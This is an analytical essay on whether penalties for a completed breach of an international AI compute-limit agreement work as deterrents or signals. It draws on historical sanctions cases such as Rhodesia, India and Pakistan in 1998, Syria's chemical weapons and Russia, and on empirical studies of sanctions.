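Kustra's argument shows that sanctions can backfire, but not how often they do. It hardly applies to measures such as suspending a state's vote, which do not change prices. But it is a reason against imposing a trade ban mainly as a symbol, because the ban could backfire rather than simply have no effect.

### When a penalty becomes a price

A penalty that avoids these effects may still be too small. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals roughly doubled at those six, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt bad about keeping the staff waiting, and now felt they were paying for the extra time.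 Another is that parents learned from the fine how little would happen if they were late.

Both explanations could apply to an AI agreement. Suppose that the parties fine the violator 10 for a run that gained it 60, and then resume normal relations. A state that had treated the ceiling as binding may start to see a forbidden run as something it can buy for 10. As with a weak embargo, other states also learn that they can bear the penalty. Critics add that such a light penalty requires little sacrifice from the states imposing it, so it may impress nobody as a signal.

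Delay reduces how much a penalty matters to the violator. Suppose the sanctions cost the violator 20 a year for four years, starting a year after the run, and its leaders discount losses by 30 percent for each year of delay. The total of 80 is then worth only about 35 to them, well below the 60 they gained. Galtung described an extreme case in Norway, which banned trade with Rhodesia but exempted contracts signed before 27 November 1965. Trade between the two countries rose at first. He compared this to rewarding a child for misbehaving at breakfast and punishing the child in the afternoon.

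A weak penalty may do more harm than none if a group has staked its reputation on it. Defenders of such penalties usually reply that doing nothing leads future violators to expect no penalty. The League of Nations imposed no sanctions when Japan occupied Manchuria in 1931, and Italy invaded Ethiopia four years later. But sanctions on Italy did not restore the League's authority. The League declared them ineffective and lifted them after nine months, and Wallensteen writes that this failure caused more intense debate than the inaction over Japan and led to the League's demise. Time magazine concluded in the 1960s that the episode had left the Italian regime stronger.

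A better reply is that a fine becomes a price only if paying it settles the matter. The parties can say that payment does not make the run lawful, keep refusing to buy services based on the model, and impose a much larger penalty for a second run. The day-care centres did none of this. A fine may also erode less of a sense of obligation in states than it did in parents, since many governments compare costs and benefits anyway. The objection remains strong against a small penalty that closes the case. If the parties cannot agree on anything larger, they would probably do better to condemn the run and withhold cooperation than to collect a token fine.

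### Lost leverage and the end of inspections

Senders can punish harder and for longer so that the penalty for a violation is not too light, but then they may lose their influence over the violator. In 1965 the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, said it would take "weeks" for Rhodesia to capitulate. Its leader, Ian Smith, held on for another 14 years. Wallensteen rejects the idea that sanctions become more effective the longer they last, because the target's economy adapts and gradually stops depending on the sender.

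Suppose that access to foreign chips is worth 80 to the violator when an embargo begins, and that each year it finds substitutes for a quarter of what it still needs from abroad. After three years, regaining access is worth only about 34, so an offer to lift the embargo would no longer persuade it to give up a second run worth 60. Similarly, *Historical Cases and Contemporary Applications* explains that the United States had little leverage over the Soviet economy because the two countries had never traded much.

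Targets also help one another adapt. AidData's *US Sanctions and the Global South* describes a shift from "isolated defiance to networked resistance". Powerful states can adapt most easily, which may explain why sanctions between the world wars worked mainly on small states, as the historian Nicholas Mulder found. The Independent Institute's review of his book says they worked best where they were least needed. Millar and Tilahun write that sanctions tend to continue even after the target complies, which makes an offer of relief harder to believe.

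Leverage cannot undo a completed violation, but the parties still need it to obtain inspections and prevent another run. Galtung made the same point about Yugoslavia. He said its exclusion from UN politics gave the world "less of a handle" on it, and he thought readmission would make its government more responsive.

Penalties can lead a target to end inspections, as may have happened in North Korea in 2009. After North Korea launched a rocket that April, the Security Council condemned the launch and agreed to extend existing sanctions to more companies and goods. The next day North Korea said it would leave the six-party talks on its nuclear programme, and it expelled international inspectors that week. It tested a nuclear device in May. The Council's response may have been only a pretext, because the talks had already stalled the previous December over how to verify North Korea's nuclear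 activities.

States have also left institutions that did not sanction them. After the League of Nations Assembly condemned its conduct in Manchuria in 1933, Japan gave notice that year that it would leave the League. Italy left in 1937, more than a year after the League lifted its sanctions on Italy. These cases are too few to show how often penalties drive states out, but they suggest that avoiding sanctions would not remove the risk that states will leave, since condemnation alone can offend a violator.

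If the parties never punish a state that threatens to leave, every important member can escape punishment by making that threat, which is Bagnoli's dilemma again. Inspections are less useful in a state that has already hidden a training run from inspectors, but they may still be the best chance of detecting the next one. The parties should therefore keep inspectors in place when they suspend a violator's other rights. Unless the penalty is permanent and unconditional, they can also shorten it in return for access.

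### What better design can fix

Two of these difficulties affect every penalty for a finished violation. The sender usually cannot verify how much the penalty did for the norm or for deterrence, and cannot be sure how the violator will react. Neither rules out punishment, but the drawbacks are much easier to see than the benefits, so the sender needs a good reason to expect the benefits. The other objections depend mostly on design. Violators are more likely to treat a small penalty as an acceptable exchange for the violation, and a permanent penalty is more likely to use up the sender's leverage. A ban on goods unrelated to the violation is the kind most likely to increase spending on the next run.

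Fixing one of these faults can make another worse. Suppose the violator gained 60 from the run, and membership of the AI agreement is worth 50 to it because members share research and defences against dangerous models. The parties would have to demand a payment of 60 to cancel the gain, but the violator will leave the agreement rather than pay more than 50 to stay.

A penalty that also applies outside the agreement can solve this problem. Suppose that a violator would lose 80 from a chip embargo if it left the agreement, but only 65 if it stayed and admitted inspectors, because the parties would then end the embargo early. Staying would save it 15 and let it keep the 50 it gets from membership, but it would still lose more than the 60 it gained from the run. This works only if chip suppliers keep up the embargo against a state that has left. If they would soon resume sales, the parties have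 to choose between a penalty smaller than the violator's gain and one that may cause it to leave, ending inspections.

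## Whether other states read sanctions as serious signals

Most of the claimed benefits of penalizing a completed violation depend on what observers conclude from the penalty. An embargo cannot warn a state that expects the next violator to escape one, or reassure voters who think their government did too little. Studies of these reactions seem to conflict, largely because they measured the reactions of different groups.

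### How the Targeted Sanctions Consortium scored signals

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium (2019), a group of more than fifty scholars and practitioners, built a database that covers all the targeted sanctions the UN Security Council imposed between 1991 and 2014, according to the Graduate Institute in Geneva, where one of the project's directors worked. Targeted sanctions include arms embargoes, asset freezes and travel bans, but not complete trade embargoes. Some lasted for decades and changed a great deal, so the researchers divided 23 sanctions regimes into 63 episodes. A new episode usually began when the Council changed the measures, their target or their purpose.

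Giumelli (2016), in *The purposes of targeted sanctions*, distinguishes the purpose of sanctions, which is how they are supposed to influence the target, from their objective, which is the policy goal behind them. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons is an objective, and a sender might pursue it by coercing, constraining or signalling. The coders recorded coercion as a purpose when a resolution made specific demands, such as joining peace talks. For constraint and signalling, they also looked at the design of the measures and the choice of targets. One episode could have all three purposes, but coercion was the main one in nearly 60 percent of cases.

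For signalling, the coders also noted which norm the Council was defending and whom it was addressing. They chose from twelve possible recipients, including government leaders, rebel factions, neighbouring states and the world at large.

The coders then gave each episode two scores for each purpose. The first, from 1 to 5, described the outcome. For signalling, the outcome scored 4 if the Council had articulated a norm and the target was strongly stigmatized, and 5 if the norm was clear and the target was fully stigmatized or isolated. The second score, from 0 to 5, described how much the UN sanctions had contributed to the outcome. A 3, which the coders called modest, meant that sanctions had reinforced other measures. Sanctions counted as effective if the outcome scored at least 4 and the contribution at least 3. The contribution score was necessary because the UN never relied on sanctions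 alone. Diplomacy accompanied them in 97 percent of cases and military force in 55 percent.

Biersteker and Hudáková (2015), in *UN sanctions and peace negotiations*, report these results:

| Purpose of the sanctions | Ineffective | Mixed | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling | 43% | 30% | 27% |
| Constraining | 56% | 17% | 27% |
| Coercing | 80% | 10% | 10% |

The percentages come from small numbers. Sanctions were effective at coercing in 5 episodes, at constraining in 16 and at signalling in 17. Another table in the same paper gives effective signalling as 25.4 percent, which would be 16 of 63 episodes. Signalling was therefore effective in about a dozen more episodes than coercing, and some of these episodes belong to the same conflict. Angola and Haiti each account for two of the effective signals.

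### Why the comparison favours signalling

A sender controls much more of a signalling outcome than of a coercive one. The Security Council can articulate a norm by writing a clear resolution, whatever the target does, but sanctions earn a 4 for coercion only if the target meets most of the Council's objectives. Biersteker and Hudáková acknowledge in a note that changing a target's behaviour is "inherently more difficult than signalling". A 4 for signalling and a 4 for coercion therefore measure different achievements, and comparing them cannot show that a government with a fixed budget would get more from signalling than from coercion.

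Stigma is a more demanding requirement because it depends on how other people treat the target. Biersteker and van Bergeijk distinguish it from shame. Some people whom the Council listed for financing terrorism felt no shame because they thought their cause was just, but their neighbours shunned them. However, a Council listing is a public mark of disgrace, so the sanction is itself part of the evidence that it worked.

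Despite these advantages, signalling was ineffective in 43 percent of episodes. Barber thought that sanctions fulfil some functions almost automatically, but signalling evidently isn't one of them. Episodes score low under the codebook when the Council invokes too many norms or states them vaguely, which suggests one way that signalling can fail. If the parties to an AI agreement cited the computing ceiling, human rights and unfair trade in a single resolution against a violator, other states might not know which of these had led to the penalty.

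Signals also succeeded more often for some objectives than for others. They were effective in two-thirds of the episodes in which the Council mainly wanted to support democracy, usually after a coup or disputed election. In Côte d'Ivoire, for example, Laurent Gbagbo refused to accept his defeat in the 2010 election. The coders judged the sanctions in the following months ineffective at coercing him but effective as a signal. He left office only when opposing forces overthrew him with French military help.

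None of the seven nuclear proliferation episodes, all involving Iran or North Korea, was effective for any purpose. These episodes resemble a breach of an AI agreement more closely than a coup does. The coders rated signalling as mixed in all three North Korean episodes and the first three Iranian ones, which generally means that the Council stated the norm and the target suffered some stigma. Wilson and Yao took the Council's unity over North Korea as evidence of a strong consensus. Both judgements may be right, since governments can agree that a weapons programme is wrong without isolating the state that runs it. But seven episodes from two countries are too few to show that signals about dangerous technology usually fall short.

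In a few cases the signal seems to have affected people other than the target. The Council's resolutions blamed Jonas Savimbi, the Angolan rebel leader, for preventing a ceasefire, which made it harder for him to gather support. When the Council listed particular Islamic charities for links to Al-Qaida, potential donors learned to check where their money was going. These donors resemble the audience for general deterrence, because they had not yet done anything wrong but might have. But they were private individuals with much less at stake than a government deciding whether to train a forbidden model.

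### A signalling game fitted to real cases

The political scientists Whang and Kim studied the narrower question of whether imposing sanctions makes a target more convinced that the sender will go further if the target resists. They used a simple game with up to three moves. The sender decides whether to impose sanctions, and if it does, the target decides whether to comply. If the target resists, the sender either backs down or escalates, for instance by using military force or covert action. The sender knows whether it is willing to escalate, but the target can only estimate this.

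Let p be the target's initial estimate of the chance that the sender would escalate. Let a be the chance that a sender who would escalate imposes sanctions, and b the chance that a bluffer does. After the target sees the sanctions, its estimate should become

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose the target initially sees a 40 percent chance that the sender is willing to escalate, and a sender willing to escalate imposes sanctions 90 percent of the time. If bluffers do so only 20 percent of the time, seeing sanctions should raise the target's estimate to 75 percent. If sanctions are so easy to impose that bluffers use them 85 percent of the time, the estimate should rise only to about 41 percent, because both kinds of sender impose sanctions almost equally often.

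Whang and Kim could not observe these probabilities, so they inferred them from states' actions. They took cases from Hufbauer's database in which the sender belonged to the Security Council or the G8 group of large economies, excluding the two world wars. They also added cases in which nobody imposed sanctions. They assumed that each state's gains and losses from an outcome depended partly on facts others could see, such as relative power and trade, and partly on facts only that state knew. They then found the gains and losses that made the recorded outcomes most likely. In this method, called structural estimation, researchers assume a decision process and use data to estimate its unknown quantities.

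The target's estimate of the chance that the sender would escalate hardly changed when sanctions began, and it changed much less than it did after military challenges. Whang and Kim concluded that sanctions burden the sender too little for a target to tell a resolved sender from a bluffer. The average initial estimate was only about 42 percent, so it had plenty of room to rise. This counts against another explanation they considered, that targets were already almost certain a great power would escalate.

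The explanation is plausible. Whang points out in *Playing to the Home Crowd* that a sender's entire trade with the target usually comes to much less than 1 percent of its economy, and that cutting off aid may cost it nothing. But Whang and Kim's estimate is an average, and it does not show that a ban on selling advanced chips to a large customer would be uninformative, because such a ban could cost the sender's companies far more than a typical sanction.

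Another reason for caution is that the method infers what targets believed without asking them, so its estimates are right only if governments reason roughly as the model assumes. Whang and Kim did avoid earlier versions of the model that tended to understate how much beliefs change. But Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2019), in *Estimating signaling games in international relations*, point out that such games often have several equilibria, or patterns of behaviour in which no player would gain by changing only its own strategy. In simulations with a known answer, the usual methods often failed to find it, however much data they had. When Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco applied their own methods to sanctions, they found that leaders who would suffer either very little or a great deal from backing down threatened sanctions more often than those in between. The usual methods missed this pattern. Crisman-Cox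 and Gibilisco did not retest Whang and Kim's result, so it may still be correct, but it is less certain than its precise numbers make it seem.

### Resolve, disapproval and hostility

Whang and Kim seem to disagree with the Consortium about whether sanctions work as signals because the two groups studied different messages. The Consortium's coders asked whether the Council had made its disapproval clear and marked out the target. Whang and Kim asked whether the target expected the sender to escalate. A state can be widely condemned and still rightly believe that nobody will use force against it.

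Sanctions may also convey hostility. In *Why Being Sanctioned Changes How You Think*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Love (2025) argues that targets object to sanctions that do them no economic harm because they take them as a sign that they and the sender are now enemies. If so, such a penalty could make a violator more hostile without making it more afraid, and a group that still wanted its cooperation over inspections would be worse off.

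A state tempted to copy a violation needs to know whether it would face sanctions too, which is not quite what any of these messages conveys. Suppose the parties to an AI agreement respond to a secret training run with a two-year chip embargo. The violator may learn nothing from the embargo about whether they would ever attack its data centres, while other states still learn that the next violator would probably face an embargo as well. To deter those states, the parties need only be willing to repeat the embargo, which is less than the willingness to escalate that Whang and Kim tried to detect. Their result therefore weakens the case for using sanctions to intimidate the violator more than the case for using them to deter imitators.

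### What leaders gain at home

Whang also studied the sender's own voters. The article starts from what a leader stands to gain from sanctions. Let A be the benefit of being seen to act, K the immediate cost of the sanctions, and C the further cost of lifting them without having won anything. If the target is certain not to comply, sanctions are still worthwhile for the leader when

A ≥ C + K

This fits a finished violation well. A sender that openly penalizes a past act and demands nothing cannot be embarrassed by the target's refusal, so C may be close to zero. In that case, the leader gains whenever A exceeds K.

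To test whether imposing sanctions makes American presidents more popular, Whang compared their monthly Gallup approval ratings with the dates on which the United States imposed sanctions. The data covered 624 months between 1948 and 1999, with new sanctions in 130 of them. Popularity might also affect a president's decision to impose sanctions, so Whang estimated the influence in both directions. In a model where presidents respond to their past ratings, approval rose by about 1.2 percentage points in the month after sanctions began. In one where they anticipate future ratings, it rose by about 3.3 points. By comparison, involvement in a more serious international crisis was associated with a rise of about 4 points in the first model. The results barely changed when Whang left out sanctions that Congress had initiated.

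These gains are modest, and approval often moves by several points from one month to the next. The ratings also cover everything a president does, and the study cannot show whether the gains lasted. Still, it supports Barber's claim that a sender can achieve secondary objectives whether or not the target gives in. It also offers weak evidence that presidents imposed sanctions more often when their ratings were low.

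Sanctions that are popular at home are harder for foreign governments to interpret, because a leader who gains votes from an embargo has a reason to impose one regardless of their view of the violation. In the formula above, a large A brings b closer to a. But popularity may also make future sanctions easier to predict. If voters reliably reward presidents for punishing treaty violators, a state considering a violation should expect the next president to punish it too, even one who cares little about the treaty. The state would learn this mainly from watching the voters, so another set of sanctions might add little.

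### People inside the target country

Julia Grauvogel, Amanda Licht and Christian von Soest found that threats of sanctions tended to increase protest in the threatened countries. They argue that a threat shows a government's opponents that foreign powers share their complaint. This differs from Galtung's "naive theory", in which hardship turns people against their leaders, because a threat can encourage protesters before anyone has become poorer. Such a signal might also have helped opponents of the government in Rhodesia, who Galtung thought could not tell how many people agreed with them.

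The result is encouraging for states that want to use sanctions to influence a repressive government's opponents. It is less useful after a secret training run, which may have few domestic opponents for a foreign threat to encourage. The result also concerns threats of sanctions, and people may react differently once sanctions are in place and their living standards have fallen.

The wider public may not read threats as senders expect. Cilizoglu, Tokdemir and Zarpli (2025), in *To punish or to reward*, ran a survey experiment with 2,522 people in Türkiye in April 2021. They studied how people's reactions to a threat of sanctions were influenced by how credible it seemed, how much economic harm they expected, and what the country would gain by complying. The results went against the researchers' expectations, which is a reason not to assume that a credible threat will push the public towards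 compliance.

### Whether follow-through changes how later targets respond

Political scientists have often assumed that a state loses credibility when it threatens sanctions and then does nothing. *Sending a Message* (Peterson 2013) tested this with American threats. Peterson argued that a government facing a threat looks at how the United States responded when other states recently resisted one. He found that targets were less likely to give way if the United States had recently backed down, and found weaker evidence that they were more likely to give way if it had recently imposed sanctions.

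This comes closer than the other studies to showing that third states draw lessons from a penalty, because each later target had been a bystander when the United States dealt with an earlier one. The imbalance between the two findings also suggests that a sender loses more by backing down from a threat than it gains by carrying one out. Governments may already expect the United States to carry out its threats, in which case another set of sanctions only confirms that expectation, while a retreat surprises them.

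This finding strengthens the case for punishing a violation of an AI agreement if the parties had promised to do so. If they had made no such promise, they would not be backing down from a threat by failing to punish, and the finding is little guide to what other states would conclude. The finding is also a reason not to threaten an embargo that the parties are unlikely to impose, because they could be more credible after carrying out a modest penalty than after abandoning a severe one.

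Peterson's evidence has limits too. The United States may choose more carefully whom to threaten after it backs down from a threat. If it then threatened only states that seemed likely to give in, the damage to its credibility would be larger than it looked. Peterson also studied states that already faced a threat themselves. A state that has not yet broken a rule or received a threat is in a different position, because it may never attract the sender's attention, especially if it can keep its violation secret.

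### The missing evidence about third states

| Study | Whose response | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted Sanctions Consortium | Mainly the target and those who deal with it | Coders' judgement of how clear the norm was and how far the target was stigmatized |
| Whang and Kim | The target government | Its belief that the sender would escalate, inferred from a model |
| Whang | The sender's voters | Monthly approval of American presidents |
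| Grauvogel, Licht and von Soest | People in the target country | Protest after threats of sanctions |
| Cilizoglu and colleagues | People in the target country | Answers to a survey about sanction threats |
| Peterson | Later targets of American threats | Whether they gave way |

None of these studies measured what uninvolved governments believe would happen to them if they broke the same rule. The Consortium came close by listing neighbouring states and the wider world among a signal's intended recipients, but the coders gave each episode a single signalling outcome rather than one for each recipient. An episode aimed at the whole world could therefore count as effective because the target had become an outcast, even if no other government had changed its mind.

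In the earlier invented example, a state held back from a forbidden run because it raised its estimate of the chance of sanctions from 50% to 90%. Nobody has shown that real sanctions change such estimates by 40 percentage points, or even by 4. Biersteker and van Bergeijk suggest that states may comply with burdensome treaties after seeing others stigmatized. This is reasonable, but the Consortium did not test it.

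Even if researchers measured a change in other states' beliefs, they would not know how those states would act on it. Biersteker and van Bergeijk note that a history of strong sanctions makes a sender's threats more credible, but also gives possible future targets a reason to avoid trading too closely with it. After seeing a chip embargo, a government might become quite sure that it would face one too, and start stockpiling chips so that it could break the ceiling anyway.

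Researchers could ask officials in other countries what they expected before and after a penalty, but a government considering a violation would have good reason to hide it. Researchers might learn more from its private records, though usually only decades later. Until then, the best available evidence is whether other countries go on to commit the same violation.

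## Whether punishing one violator deters the next

Researchers can count the countries that break a rule after another country is punished for breaking it. To learn whether the punishment deterred anyone, they also need to know how many countries would have broken the rule without it. This is hard to determine because states rarely announce that they have decided against a violation.

### Violations that never happened

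Most research on sanctions starts with imposed sanctions. Jones and Portela report that Hufbauer and his co-authors, who built the most influential database, judged 34 percent of twentieth-century sanctions successful. But by the time a sender imposes sanctions, the target has usually decided that it can tolerate them. The governments that fear sanctions most have already obeyed the rule, so the count excludes them.

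Suppose twenty governments would like to train an AI model above the agreed ceiling, and the threat of a chip embargo stops sixteen of them. The four that go ahead are probably those that can make their own chips or want the model most, so imposing the embargo on them changes the conduct of only one. Anyone who studied the four embargoes would find a success rate of 25 percent, although the threat had prevented 80 percent of the violations. It would be just as easy to overstate the threat's effect by crediting it with the restraint of another 150 governments that may never have wanted such a model.

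Even if the count of sixteen were correct, it would not show that punishing an earlier violator had helped. If the penalties written into the treaty would have stopped fifteen of the sixteen anyway, the punishment prevented one violation.

The political scientist Robert Pape proposed crediting sanctions with success only if the target conceded a significant part of the sender's demands, did so after the sender threatened or imposed sanctions, and had no more credible reason for conceding. Jones and Portela think even this test is hard to apply, because both sides have reasons to misrepresent why a target gave way. Deterrence is harder still to establish, because a deterred state makes no visible concession and the case for deterrence depends on ruling out the state's other reasons for holding back.

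### Nuclear programmes that dependent states did not start

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) argues that leaders consider the risk of sanctions before they start a nuclear weapons programme. If they believe the threat and their country depends heavily on the United States, they don't start. Most of the states that start anyway have little to lose from sanctions, so the sanctions the United States imposes usually fail.

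Miller's test relies on a series of laws that Congress passed from 1976, requiring penalties for states that took certain steps towards nuclear weapons. Before then, the United States had not consistently punished such states. If Miller is right, dependence on the United States, including trade, aid and the presence of American troops, should have held states back more strongly after the change than before it. Miller analysed countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 and found that dependent states were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons once the laws were in force. According to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile, nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did so afterwards. In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) attributes most of this decline to the threat of sanctions.

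Miller also compiled a list of American sanctions against programmes that were already running, and they succeeded in only 3 of 22 cases. Matthew Fuhrmann compares judging sanctions by these cases to judging a traffic law by the drivers who got tickets, in Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable XI-9*, a set of reviews of Miller's later book. Sanctions sometimes worked when they came as a surprise. South Korea and Taiwan had both started their programmes before Congress passed the sanctions laws, and both abandoned the programmes under American pressure.

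The reviewers offer several other explanations for the decline. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and all its members except five recognized nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In the mid-1970s the main exporters of nuclear technology began to coordinate limits on what they sold. Andrew Coe adds that the Soviet Union was restraining its allies as part of a tacit bargain with the United States.

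Miller has a good answer to the first two. Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty was in force but the sanctions laws were not. Export limits applied to everyone, yet since the late 1970s no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a programme, while several others have. When Miller added treaty membership to his statistical analysis, both it and dependence on the United States reduced the chance that a state would pursue nuclear weapons.

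He also concedes Julia Macdonald's objection that he has little direct evidence of what foreign leaders thought. Taiwan's government, for example, may have believed American threats but carried on because it expected to hide the programme. He therefore makes a strong case that a threat of sanctions deterred dependent states, but he mostly infers their reasoning from what they did.

Some of the best evidence that sanctions deter comes from American laws that Miller traces to India's first nuclear test, in May 1974. The United States, the test's main opponent, hardly punished India for it and went on supplying fuel to an Indian nuclear power station for years. Congress concentrated on writing penalties for the next country. The evidence is therefore less informative than it might seem about punishing a violation that has already happened. A group of states might likewise respond to a secret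 training run by binding itself to punish the next one, and do little to the first violator.

There are two reasons for caution about this. The United States also began to impose sanctions regularly in the late 1970s, so nobody can separate the effect of the laws from the effect of seeing them enforced. Also, a promise to punish the next violator becomes less believable if it is made repeatedly. A group that responded to a second run by writing another law would have shown that its laws meant little.

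Potential violators also notice what happens to states that comply. *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller's commentary for the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that sanctions deter only if a government believes it can avoid them by complying. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War and stayed under sanctions. Iran was keeping to its 2015 nuclear agreement when the United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions.

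### India and Pakistan after the 1998 tests

The clearest example of an automatic penalty for a finished act is the American response to the nuclear tests of May 1998. India tested on the 11th and 13th, and Pakistan on the 28th and 30th. Neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but an American law, the Glenn Amendment, applied to both.

Highsmith, who worked on the 1998 sanctions as a State Department lawyer, describes what the law required in *Would the U.S. Sanction Allies Seeking the Bomb?* (2023). Once the president determined that a country without recognized nuclear status had exploded a nuclear device, the United States had to end most aid, all arms sales and all government credit to that country. It also had to stop exports of certain technologies, prohibit American banks from lending to the country's government except to buy food, and oppose loans from bodies such as the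 World Bank. The president could not waive any of these sanctions, and people familiar with the law called it a "death sentence".

President Bill Clinton imposed the sanctions on India on 13 May. Pakistan had the strongest reason to copy India, and it now knew exactly what penalties it would face. It was less able than India to bear them, because it had little foreign currency and relied on international loans. It also depended on the United States, and Clinton offered it aid if it held back. Neither the prospect of sanctions nor the offer of aid deterred Pakistan, which tested fifteen days after the sanctions on India were imposed.

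Perhaps no economic penalty would have deterred Pakistan, which had fought three wars with India and whose government was under great pressure at home to match India's tests. Or Pakistani leaders may have expected the sanctions to be short. They had some reason to, since the United States had cut off aid over Pakistan's nuclear activities in 1979 and then set the penalty aside when it needed Pakistan's help after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

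The sanctions did turn out to be short. In July 1998 Congress exempted credit for food exports so that American farmers could keep selling wheat to Pakistan. By the autumn it had let the president waive many of the other measures, and Clinton eased sanctions on both India and Pakistan in November. George W. Bush lifted most of what remained in September 2001, soon after the attacks on New York and Washington, when the United States again needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. In 2008 American diplomats persuaded the main nuclear exporters to exempt India from their usual restrictions.

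Other governments could learn from this that a country that mattered to the United States could expect relief within months, even under a law designed to prevent such relief. But they could also learn that the damage outlasts the sanctions, since Highsmith says that both economies suffered for much longer than the sanctions lasted, partly because they lost foreign investment. He also warns that an ally could not count on the same treatment, since Congress might refuse a waiver, delay it or grant only part of what the ally needed.

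*Averting Catastrophe*, a legal article on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, argues that the treaty is losing its power to deter because other countries, and the Security Council in particular, are often reluctant to impose serious sanctions. The 1998 case supports the claim of reluctance, but it is weaker evidence that reluctance led to more violations. Only North Korea has openly tested a first nuclear weapon since, and it had little trade with the United States to lose. Very few other governments had a weapon to test. If Miller is right, long before 1998 the threat of sanctions had already discouraged most governments that depended on the United States from trying to build one.

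India and Pakistan are not known to have tested again. The sanctions may have contributed, but both governments had announced that they would stop testing, and they may have learned what they needed from the tests they had already done. After 2008 India also risked losing its nuclear trade if it tested. If the sanctions failed to deter other countries, it was more likely because they were brief than because they were too small.

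### Chemical weapons in Syria and beyond

A violator can break a ban on chemical weapons many times, which makes it easier to see whether a penalty changed anything. In August 2013, a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed hundreds of people. The United States blamed the Syrian army and prepared air strikes, but accepted a Russian proposal instead. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

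This response mostly constrained Syria. It removed a large stockpile but imposed no separate penalty for the attack. Western governments had already placed heavy sanctions on Syria for its repression of protests since 2011, so they had little economic pressure left to add.

The Syrian army then turned to chlorine, which is easy to obtain because industry uses it widely. The Global Public Policy Institute, a research group in Berlin, counted at least 336 chemical attacks in the war by early 2019. It attributed about 98 percent of them to the government, and found that roughly nine in ten came after August 2013. In April 2017 the army used sarin again, in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base used for the attack, and froze the assets of 271 employees of the government laboratory that developed the weapons. A year later, a chlorine attack in Douma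 killed 43 people, according to international investigators. The United States, Britain and France responded with a larger round of air strikes.

Reports of chemical attacks nearly stopped after that, although the United States accused Syria of using chlorine again in May 2019. The larger strikes may have deterred further attacks, but by mid-2018 the army had also recaptured most of the opposition areas near Damascus, so it had less use for gas. In 2021 the convention's members used its enforcement clause to suspend Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any country, but that was too late to explain the change.

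Russia faced much smaller penalties. In March 2018 Russian agents used a nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former spy, in the English city of Salisbury. More than twenty countries expelled about 150 Russian officials in total, and the United States imposed sanctions under a 1991 law on chemical weapons. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from a nerve agent of the same family. The European Union responded by sanctioning six Russian officials and a research institute. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, against Ukrainian troops.

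The penalties did not end Russia's use of chemical weapons. They were small, and most fell on diplomats or on officials with little property in the West. The later sanctions over Ukraine were far larger, but they punished the invasion, and once Russia was under them it had little more to lose by also using gas. Syria was in the same position after 2011.

The norm against chemical weapons has nevertheless survived among other states. The convention has 193 members, and few governments have faced serious accusations of use in recent years. The United States accused North Korea of using a nerve agent to kill its leader's half-brother at a Malaysian airport in 2017, and Sudan of using chemical weapons in its civil war in 2024. Syria and Russia always denied the charges against them. In Zimmermann and colleagues' terms, they disputed the norm's application but not its validity, and norms tend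 to survive that kind of dispute.

It is hard to credit the penalties against Syria with deterring other governments from using chemical weapons. Most countries had destroyed their stockpiles or never had any. Gas is also of limited use against soldiers with masks, and armies have mainly found it useful against civilians and poorly equipped rebels. A government not fighting that kind of war has little to gain from copying Syria. The penalties may have helped preserve the rule by showing that other states still treated chemical attacks as violations, but too few governments were tempted to use gas for anyone to tell whether the penalties deterred them.

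### Russia in 2014 and 2022

Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014 and then backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. The United States and the European Union first froze the assets of selected officials and businessmen. In July, after a missile from separatist territory destroyed a Malaysian airliner, they restricted lending to Russian banks and sales of oil technology and arms. They did not restrict Russia's gas exports, and in 2021 Russia still supplied more than 40 percent of the European Union's gas imports.

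The International Monetary Fund estimated that sanctions had slowed Russian growth by only about 0.2 percentage points a year between 2014 and 2018, less than the fall in oil prices had. The Russian government also had eight years to prepare for further sanctions, and by early 2022 it had built up about $630 billion in foreign reserves.

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments repeatedly warned of much harsher sanctions. After it, they froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said a month later that nobody could have imagined the freeze. If he was sincere, Russia's leaders had expected something closer to the 2014 sanctions over Crimea. The mild response to the first violation would then have helped make the second seem worth the risk, as the argument for deterrence predicts.

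But Lavrov also had a reason to call the freeze outrageous, and other explanations are at least as strong. Vladimir Putin seems to have expected Ukraine to fall within days, which would have left Western governments little time to organize. He also cared far more about controlling Ukraine than about economic growth, so harsher sanctions in 2014 might have changed nothing. A few days before the invasion, Vice-President Kamala Harris said the purpose of sanctions was deterrence, but in March 2022 President Joe Biden said that "sanctions never deter".

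Supporters of the 2014 sanctions can reply that Russia might have gone further that year without them. It stopped well short of the territory some separatists wanted. However, the Ukrainian army was also resisting, and Russia had to consider the losses a wider war would bring.

The 2014 sanctions were also aimed at more than the annexation of Crimea. The European Union tied its main economic measures to a ceasefire agreement for eastern Ukraine and kept a separate, narrower set of restrictions for Crimea. The heavier penalty was therefore tied more to a conflict that Russia could still end than to the territory it had already taken. A government considering an annexation could reasonably have concluded that the annexation itself would bring a fairly light penalty.

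Nobody yet knows how the much larger sanctions of 2022 affected other governments' plans. China matters most, because it claims Taiwan and has not ruled out force. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in February 2023 that Russia's experience had probably reinforced Chinese leaders' doubts that an invasion would succeed. Russia had suffered heavy battlefield losses as well as sanctions, and Burns did not separate their effects.

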